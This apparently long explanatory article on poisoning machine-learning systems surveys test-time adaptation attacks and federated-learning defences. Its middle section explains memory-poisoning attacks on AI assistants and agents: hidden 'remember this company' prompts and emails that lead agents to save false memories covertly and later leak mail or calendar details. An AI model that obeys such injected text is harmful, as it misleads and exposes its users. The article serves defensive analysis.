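| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

The 2023 attack lost most of its effect, and even the new attacks hardly affected CoTTA and ROID, which change the model more cautiously. But on ImageNet photographs, an older attack that sent its malicious pictures in concentrated bursts raised both methods' error rates by nearly ten percentage points.

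The new attacks also relied on feedback. The attacker submitted pictures, saw the model's answers and used them to keep a private imitation of the adapted model up to date. Someone who sends pictures to a stranger's phone normally doesn't see how the phone classifies them. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no feedback and worked only from the original model. The error rate still rose to 63% with Tent, but stayed below 20% with a more selective method called SAR.

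A stranger could therefore probably damage the classifier on a phone that used the simplest kind of adaptation on incoming pictures, but none of these experiments tested this. They simulated cloud services that mix many users' pictures, where an attacker can be sure of getting pictures into the batch. On a phone, the sender would have to get enough pictures past the owner and into the classifier at roughly the same time.

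Researchers are still developing both attacks and defences. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the adapted model misclassify only inputs with a trigger, while its other predictions look normal. In effect, the attacker plants a backdoor after training. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests a defence on image streams whose malicious share ranges from zero to 100%.

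### False memories in AI assistants

Many AI assistants personalise their answers by keeping notes about the user, such as preferences, contacts and past projects. The software adds some of these notes to the language model's input in later conversations. If $r$ is the user's new request, $M$ the stored notes and $w$ the model's parameters, the answer is

$$\text{answer} = F_w(r, M)$$

An attack on the memory changes $M$, which is text, but not $w$, which is usually the same for every user. Researchers and companies call this memory poisoning, although NIST's definition reserves "poisoning" for interference with training. Consumer assistants often keep the notes in the cloud, so an attacker often doesn't need to break into the user's phone.

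Unlike a corrupt training sample, a false note doesn't need hundreds of gradient steps. A single sentence can take full effect the next time the software adds it to the input. The note is also easier to remove than a backdoor, because deleting the sentence takes it out of $M$ completely, while nobody can identify which parameters hold a backdoor and delete them.

Companies already try to plant such notes. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had found 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, all designed to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons on their websites that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with the request already filled in, including the instruction to remember the company. All 31 were real businesses, in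 fields such as health and finance, and one sold security products. Software for making the buttons was freely available.

The report counts attempts but doesn't give a success rate. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The attack also works only if the user clicks, and the user can delete the note afterwards in the assistant's settings. But people rarely look there, and they have little reason to check when they get a biased recommendation weeks later.

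An email can do the same without the user clicking anything if an agent reads the user's mail. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called MemGhost on agents that can read email, edit files and run scheduled tasks. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack counts as a success only if the agent saves a false memory, doesn't reveal this in its visible replies, and behaves differently in a later session because of the memory.

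The researchers trained a language model to write these emails by testing its drafts on their own imitation agent. Drafts that the imitation saved to memory tended to work on real agents too, so an attacker could use it to predict which emails would succeed. The researchers then tested the attack on 56 new cases, including false facts and false preferences about health, money and computer security.

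| Agent and language model | Agent checks mail on a schedule | User asks it to check mail | User also asks what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes with GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Emails that just told the agent to quietly save something never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. MemGhost worked best when the agent checked mail on its own, because the user was less likely to see what it was doing. Asking the agent to report its actions almost eliminated complete successes on OpenClaw, mainly because the reports exposed the attack. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry.

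An attacker with an arbitrary lie in mind should expect lower success rates than these, because Zhang and colleagues screened their test cases. They wrote each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw's files and kept only the 108 that made GPT-5.4 behave as intended. They also assumed that users don't inspect the agent's memory or its record of actions, which seems realistic for most people.

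OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files on the machine where it runs. If that machine belongs to the user, the attack is close to a direct counterexample to the 2017 claim, because a stranger can change personal data on the user's device by sending one email. The agent has permission to edit the files and makes the change itself. The attack also succeeded in 86% of cases when the researchers switched OpenClaw to Mem0, a memory database, and let the agent check mail on a schedule.

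In other attacks, a false memory might expose the user's private information. In an example from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves this as a fact and later sends the user's mail for that colleague to the attacker. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the user asks an agent about a document that contains a hidden rule. If the agent saves the rule, it may add the attacker's account to a calendar event that the user creates later, which reveals the details of the meeting.

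Some published memory attacks require more than the ability to send something. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a single interaction to plant a record meant to change later answers on one topic, such as health. The topic works much like a backdoor's trigger, since the software is unlikely to retrieve the record for unrelated questions. In the best results, the software retrieved the record for 35.4% of questions on the topic, and the model gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of the cases where the record was retrieved. Even if both figures came from the same test, the attack would affect only about 27% of questions on the topic.

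Tian and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the language model's parameters, which is realistic for open models but not for closed ones. The attacker had to submit the prompt to the agent personally or through a tool they had already compromised. For a private assistant, that is more like a break-in than sending an email is.

The requirement is easier to meet when several people use the same memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed that one user could plant harmful records by asking an agent questions, and those records could then mislead the agent when it answered other users. According to the survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), agents often share memory across sessions, users or services. An attack on such a memory is more like a dishonest volunteer's attack on the shared model than an attack on one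 person's copy.

### Where the 2017 claim holds

An outsider has almost no way to affect a phone's motion sensor readings from a distance. The best option may be to call the phone so that it vibrates. Suppose an attacker wants the activity app to treat vibration as a sign of sitting. The attacker could keep calling the owner during office hours, when the owner is probably at a desk. If the app happens to ask for a label while the phone is vibrating, the owner truthfully answers "sitting".

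That label helps the attacker little, because the model already predicts it and so learns almost nothing about the vibration. A volunteer can get around this by bouncing a leg while sitting, which makes the recording look like walking, but a vibrating motor is unlikely to have the same effect.

The timing is also difficult. If the app asks for 20 labels a week, spread evenly over 112 waking hours, ten minutes of calls have about a 3% chance of coinciding with a request. A keyboard that learns only from what its owner types should be similarly hard to reach, but one that also learns from pasted text may be easier.

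Personal models can still inherit poison from the shared model, which an attacker anywhere can poison by volunteering data. Their protection against direct attacks also depends on the owner answering the app's prompts. Because answering is a nuisance, a developer might replace the prompts with test-time adaptation, in which the model learns from its own predictions. An attacker would then no longer need the owner to give a truthful answer that happens to help the attack. Movements that the model already misclassifies would be enough, although someone would still have to move the phone to produce them.

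## Which defences work at each stage?

Defences for the shared model either limit how much each contributor can change it or discard contributions that look different from the rest. They can stop a few attackers from ruining the model, but they are less reliable against backdoors and tend to exclude honest people whose data are unusual. A phone that trains a personal model has no other contributors to compare, so it must rely on simpler checks, which researchers have hardly tested against poisoning.

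### Replacing the average

Model replacement works because one extreme value can shift an average by any amount. Clipping limits the damage by dividing each update $\Delta$ by $\max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert/M)$ before the server averages the updates, so that no update's length exceeds $M$. With the coordinate-wise median, the server instead sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. With the trimmed mean, it drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

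Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one of them. If the server expects at most $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it picks the update

$$\arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The chosen update is the one with the closest neighbours, and the method requires that $2f+2 < n$.

Suppose five phones send updates for a single parameter. The four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth phone belongs to an attacker and sends −20. The plain average is then

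$$\frac{0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.5 - 20}{5} = -3.12$$

and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $b = 1$ drops −20 and 1.5 and averages the other three values to 0.97. The table adds clipping and Krum, along with a subtler attacker who sends 0.75.

| Rule | Attacker sends −20 | Attacker sends 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.12 | 1.03 |
| Clipping at 2, then averaging | 0.48 | 1.03 |
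| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The median and the trimmed mean are the same in both columns, because once the attacker's value is the lowest, it doesn't matter how low it is. With Krum, the modest lie does more harm than the huge one because it gives the honest phone that sent 0.8 a close neighbour, so Krum selects that phone's update.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) present *SLSGD*, a method for training on phones and similar devices. They prove that the trimmed mean, which drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values of each parameter, keeps the error bounded when $q$ of $k$ clients are malicious, as long as $q \leq b$ and $2b < k$. Their bound contains the factor $k(k+b)/(k-b-q)^2$. With ten clients and $b$ equal to the number of attackers, this factor is 1.7 for one attacker and 35 for four, so the guarantee can be weak even when the attackers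 are a minority. *SLSGD* also lets the server move only part of the way towards each new aggregate, which slows both attacks and honest learning.

The developer of the 2017 system pools recordings and doesn't receive model updates, but could limit how many windows each volunteer contributes per activity. The WISDM data has about nine "sitting" windows per person. If the developer accepted at most 18 "sitting" windows from each volunteer, the two who label their standing windows "sitting" could supply only 36 false labels, compared with 247 correctly labelled standing windows. This limit would probably defeat that attack, but the 2017 study didn't test it, and a person with several accounts could get around it.

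### Honest users who look like attackers

In the earlier example of model replacement, nine phones sent 0 for the double-tap parameter and the attacker's phone sent 50. The median is 0, so the backdoor fails. But if the tenth phone instead belonged to an honest person who walks with a cane, and the parameter responded to the cane's tap, the median would still be 0 and the model would never learn to recognise that person's walk.

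*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an extreme case. If about half the clients hold the value 1 and the others hold −1, the true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return 1 or −1. In one of the paper's experiments, 20 clients, none of them malicious, trained a model to read handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the clients held different digits. Krum and the median both lost accuracy, mainly because the model learned only the two or three most common digits.

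In a second experiment, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and copied the updates of one honest client. The server can't filter out such copies without also filtering out the original. This "mimic" attack did little harm to plain averaging but a lot to the rules meant to be safer. The table shows accuracy in both experiments, with and without a remedy called bucketing.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
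|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping (limits each update's distance from a guess at the average) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard updates from unusual people. However, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that every attacker may land in a different group. With groups of two, this doubles the malicious share of what the server compares.

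No aggregation rule can solve the problem completely. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training method there are cases in which

$$\text{expected excess loss} \;\geq\; C\,\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest share of clients that may be malicious, and $\zeta^2$ is the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, which measures how much honest clients differ. The curvature of the loss is at least $\mu$, and $C$ is a constant. Neither more data nor more rounds of training lowers this limit.

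To see why, suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and each of 100 clients has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, with $a = 0$ for 90 of them and $a = 1$ for the other ten. The best value of $w$ is 0.1 if those ten are honest and 0 if they are attackers. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so its choice of $w$ must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. An error of 0.05 adds 0.00125 to the loss, about a seventh of $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, which is $0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.009$.

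The limit disappears if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero as training ends, so an attacker whose gradients don't shrink becomes easy to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such a fit realistic for large networks, but it seems less likely for a network with 6,406 parameters that has to tell one person's slow stair-climbing from another's brisk walk.

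### How the rules did in recent tests

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also compares the defences. The table gives averages for small colour photographs when 4 of 20 clients are malicious. The targeted attacks are mostly backdoors. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. FLAME discards updates that point in unusual directions, clips the rest and adds noise.

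| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Accuracy under targeted attacks | Success rate of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 57.2% | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Clipping | 65.4% | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| Median | 68.8% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8% | 69.8% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 61.8% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6% | 68.0% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 72.0% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
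| FLAME | 67.4% | 67.8% | 17.9% |

The median and the trimmed mean protected accuracy but did little to stop backdoors. A malicious client that trains normally on backdoor samples probably sends values within the honest range for most parameters, so sorting the values doesn't remove the bias it adds. Krum and Multi-Krum blocked most of these attacks, but the attackers hadn't designed their triggers to evade either rule. PFedBA, which optimises its trigger, evaded Multi-Krum in the experiments on personal models.

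Defences did worse when clients' data differed. In one such setting, with a single gradient step per round, accuracy under untargeted attacks averaged 43.9% with Krum and 51.1% with no defence. With bucketing it averaged only 24.2%, probably because the benchmark combined bucketing with Krum, which can't handle four malicious groups out of ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers.

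FLTrust was the most dependable defence against untargeted attacks. In a separate test on handwritten digits, raising the share of malicious participants from 10% to 48% reduced its accuracy by about one percentage point and Krum's by about 35. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority because the server relies on its own data. A developer who has recorded a few people in a laboratory, as the WISDM Lab did, already has such data.

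Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that most defences fail because they cover only half the range of attacks. Outlier filters and robust averages stop updates that differ a lot from honest ones but let small deviations through. Retraining the shared model on clean data has the opposite weakness, since it removes a weakly planted backdoor but not a strong one. An attacker who knows the defence can choose a deviation of the size it misses.

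In one test, the attacker knew every honest update in advance, as well as the server's rule for combining updates and its settings. A single malicious client out of 20 was enough to defeat Krum, a rule that keeps only one update per round. The client started with the update it wanted to send and moved it towards the honest average just far enough for Krum to select it. That update then counted for the whole round, whereas a plain average would have given it a weight of one twentieth.

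All seven defences the researchers tried failed against one to four malicious clients. They then combined outlier filters or robust averages with retraining on 2,000 clean images, about 4% of the training data. They retrained with unusually high learning rates and clipped the gradients to avoid destroying the model.

| First defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed after adding clean retraining | Backdoor success rate after retraining |
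|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics (scores updates by three kinds of distance) | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |

The top three combinations also remained undefeated when clients had different data. But Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as defeated only if the backdoor works on more than half of triggered inputs. A fall detector with a backdoor that works 35% of the time would still be dangerous, even though its defence would count as undefeated. Models using the top three combinations also scored 75% to 80% on ordinary photographs, compared with about 84% for an undefended model under attack.

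The researchers' claim that the combination stops even the best-informed attacker also depends on a theory in which only the size of a deviation matters. They didn't test attacks that exploit its direction, as PFedBA does, though these may be the most likely to survive the retraining.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for clean data by learning what honest updates look like during the first rounds of training. The paper reports that filtering out updates that don't fit this profile raised accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. But the method assumes that no attacker takes part in those rounds, which is nearly as demanding as having clean data. Xie and colleagues warn that attackers can behave well for a while, so a client's good record doesn't prove that it is honest.

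### What differential privacy guarantees

Developers usually provide differential privacy by clipping each contribution and adding random noise to the total. Training is then partly random, and the guarantee concerns probabilities. If two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one sample, then for any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(\text{model from } D \in S) \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model from } D' \in S)$$

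A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and a stronger guarantee. Suppose honest data would, with probability $p$, produce a model in which a double tap means "sitting". One corrupt sample can raise that probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}p$. Each additional corrupt sample allows another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ corrupt samples can raise it to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p$.

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use this argument to bound what an attacker can achieve. They give each model a score that is lower the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. With $k$ corrupt samples, the attacker can't reduce the expected score below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. Cutting the expected score by a factor of $\tau$ therefore takes at least $(\ln \tau)/\varepsilon$ corrupt samples.

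The guarantee weakens quickly. The table assumes that honest training would produce the backdoor by chance once in a thousand runs.

| Corrupt samples | Highest possible chance of a backdoor, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Highest possible chance, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No limit |
| 50 | 15% | No limit |
| 70 | No limit | No limit |

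These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and succeeded once they could change enough samples, but the protection seemed stronger than the theory guarantees. However, many systems use a looser definition that also allows a small additional probability of failure, and the theory then no longer rules out an attack that reduces the cost to zero.

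In the theorem, $k$ is the number of corrupted samples, not the number of malicious contributors. A volunteer who contributes 150 windows can corrupt all of them, so $k$ would be 150, far beyond any limit in the table. To protect against $k$ bad contributors, the developer has to clip each person's whole contribution and add enough noise to mask it. One person makes up 3% of a pool of 34 volunteers but only a millionth of a pool of a million. The noise therefore reduces accuracy only slightly for a keyboard with millions of users, but substantially for a small project.

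Fake accounts gain more influence when phones add the noise by randomising their own answers, as in the emoji survey described earlier. They get no such advantage when the server adds the noise after clipping.

### Inspecting updates that nobody can see

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require access to individual updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server because an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google could add it to the system that trained models for its phone keyboard. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel out in the sum.

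For the five updates in the worked example, the server would receive only their sum, −15.6. That would show that something was wrong but not which phone was responsible. If the server discarded the whole round, one attacker could halt training whenever the server selected their phone. The sum wouldn't reveal the attacker who sent 0.75.

If a backdoor came to light later, investigators couldn't trace it to its sender either, because Google's system never wrote individual updates to permanent storage. It kept them only in memory so that nobody could steal them from the data centre.

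The operator can still test the finished model. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that the server can have phones evaluate a model on data they haven't used for training. This would catch an attack that lowers overall accuracy, unless many of the testing phones are also malicious. It wouldn't catch a backdoor, because honest phones' test data don't contain the trigger.

Cryptographers have tried to resolve the conflict with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about a number without revealing the number. A phone could clip its update, encrypt it and attach a proof that its length is at most $M$. The server would reject any update without a valid proof. Fenaux and colleagues note that such proofs are efficient enough to be practical. But the proofs only enforce clipping, which an attacker can get past. In their experiments, one malicious client out of 20 did so with a 90%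 success rate by sending the longest update that the rule allowed.

Trusted execution environments, which Google already uses to train its keyboard models, offer another way to inspect updates while keeping them private. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google design that uses this hardware and accepts updates as well as data. The program inside the hardware can read each upload, so it could compute a median or run Krum without showing individual updates to anyone at Google. The paper discusses clipping and noise as protection for users' privacy, but doesn't test any defence against poisoning.

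In this design, each upload also lists every computation that may ever use it. That protects users from an operator who changes their mind, but any search for poison has to be on the list from the start. If researchers invent a better backdoor detector next year, the operator can't run it on this year's uploads.

### Real phones and fake ones

All these limits apply to each contributor, so they depend on the system's ability to stop one person from posing as many. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so its system could not check users' identities. It relied instead on Android's remote attestation, in which a phone provides evidence that the device and the app are genuine.

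Attestation should stop emulated phones and altered apps, which removes the easiest ways to send an update of 50. It also makes fake contributors more expensive. If the server also limits how much each phone can contribute, an attacker who could open 250 accounts for $65 might instead need 250 real phones, which would cost $12,500 at $50 per used phone.

Attestation doesn't protect against dishonest people using genuine phones. A volunteer who stands still and reports "sitting" passes every check of the device. Bonawitz and colleagues mention content farms, where people use uncompromised phones to steer a model, as a danger their system doesn't address. They also give no figures on how much poisoning attestation prevents. Xie and colleagues note that individual users, too, can feed a phone false data without breaking into its operating system.

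The newer Google design reverses the direction of attestation, so that the server proves to phones what it will do with their data. Eichner and colleagues discuss fake clients as a threat to privacy. A dishonest operator could mix one real user with many fake ones whose data are all zero, and the total would then reveal the real user's data. Their design protects that user by guaranteeing enough noise even if everyone else is fake. This guarantee doesn't imply that the model is safe from fake clients that try to corrupt it.

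Two proposals would check more of what happens on the client. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (2024) would require proof that a device ran the right program, and *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) applies attestation to clients that may send anything. Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only that the phone processed its sensor readings correctly, not what the person carrying it was doing.

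The server can also look for fake clients by their behaviour. A defence called FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, since one attacker's many accounts tend to push the model in the same direction. This can also reduce the weight of honest people with similar habits. In the benchmark on handwritten digits, FoolsGold cut the average success rate of targeted attacks from 77% to 48%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 50%.

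Few developers may use any of this, since only three of the 14 software platforms in the 2026 survey listed a defence against poisoning.

### Checks a phone can run alone

Researchers have tested some defences for personal models, including the check on the direction of face-template updates and the tools that try to remove a backdoor from a user's copy. The following checks are mostly proposals as defences against poisoning. Real systems contain parts of them, but the personalisation experiments described earlier didn't test them against an attacker, except for a method similar to the second check.

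#### Comparing the new model with the old one

The phone could set aside some labelled windows and adopt the retrained model only if it beats the shared model on them. This check would help even without attackers, since the personal model in the 2017 experiment started out worse than the shared one.

Corrupt held-out windows can distort this test, just as they can distort early stopping. Suppose the phone holds out ten windows, and five of them record standing but are labelled "sitting". The shared model matches the labels on four of the five correctly labelled windows and none of the mislabelled ones, so it scores 40%. A personal model that has learned the false label may score 90%, so the phone would choose the poisoned model.

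Small test sets can also miss rare activities. Standing makes up 4.6% of the WISDM windows, so a random set of 20 windows has a 39% chance of containing none ($0.954^{20}$). An attack that affects only standing would then have no effect on the score. Even a large test set would miss a backdoor if it didn't contain the backdoor's trigger.

The developer could address the first problem by sending a few hundred test windows with the shared model, signed so that the phone can detect changes. A personal model that no longer recognised ordinary standing would fail this test, even if every window stored on the phone were corrupt. The developer would have to record the test windows with staff or consenting volunteers, since every user would receive them. The phone might also keep rejecting the personal model of someone who stands in an unusual way.

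#### Limiting the distance from the shared model

The phone could reject any personal model whose parameters are more than a distance $R$ from those of the shared model. This applies clipping to personalisation and would stop an attacker from using the retraining to replace the whole model.

A smaller attack is harder to distinguish from honest learning. Suppose the shared model gives a standing window a 98% probability of standing and 2% of sitting, and the attacker changes only the two activities' constants. The attacker has to move each constant by about 1.95, a combined distance of 2.75, to make the two activities equally likely. If the shared model instead swaps the two activities for this owner, with the same confidence, the owner's honest corrections have to move the constants the same distance, so any $R$ that blocks the attack also blocks the corrections.

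If the shared model is poisoned, limiting how far a personal model can move from it helps keep the poison in place. A personal model that inherits a poisoned double-tap parameter of 5 hasn't moved at all, so it passes any limit. Ditto uses a similar penalty on distance, and backdoors often survived it.

#### Recording where each sample came from

The phone could record which sensor or app supplied each stored sample, when it arrived and who labelled it. A document sorter could then train only on files its owner wrote and leave out emails from strangers. If the owner later found malware on the device, the phone could delete every sample that arrived while the malware was there.

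An attacker with full control of the operating system can forge these records. Separate hardware that signs each reading as it leaves the sensor would make forgery harder, but its signatures would still be valid if a thief were carrying the phone. The real source can also be lost when software rewrites a sample. If an AI assistant turns a stranger's email into a note, the record should still name the stranger as the source, not the assistant.

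Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps encrypt stored training data, limit how much they keep and delete old samples after a set time. Deletion limits how long corrupt samples remain, but it leaves fewer clean samples to offset their effect.

#### Asking the owner

The activity app already asks its owner to confirm each activity, but it has no way to check who answers. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan would keep most other people from answering, but it would make a tedious task worse. It wouldn't help when a stranger poisons a spam filter by sending an email that the owner truthfully marks as spam.

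The phone could ask for a second confirmation only when a label contradicts the shared model. For example, it would ask again if the user answers "sitting" when the shared model gives "sitting" a probability of 2%. Such samples change the model most, so a few extra questions would prevent much of the harm. But the phone also learns most about its owner from these samples, and people who have to confirm every correction may stop making them. A poisoned shared model would make this worse, since the phone would ask again about true labels and accept false ones.

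#### Keeping a clean copy

The phone could keep the original shared model and earlier versions of the personal one, and return to one of them if something goes wrong. This takes little storage for the 2017 network. At four bytes per parameter, one version takes up about 26 kilobytes, and a hundred take up less than 3 megabytes.

Restoring an earlier saved copy of the model helps only if someone notices the attack and knows roughly when it began. The phone also has to remove the corrupt samples before it retrains. An attacker with full control can replace the saved copies. In that case, the phone could download the shared model again and check the developer's signature. The signature check doesn't help if the shared model was already poisoned when the developer signed it.

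In that case, the developer has to release a repaired shared model, and each phone has to discard its personal model and train a new one from the repaired version. A phone that deleted its owner's samples after training has to collect new ones, while a phone that kept them can retrain at once but would also train on any poisoned ones. Good records of where the samples came from would let the phone leave those out.
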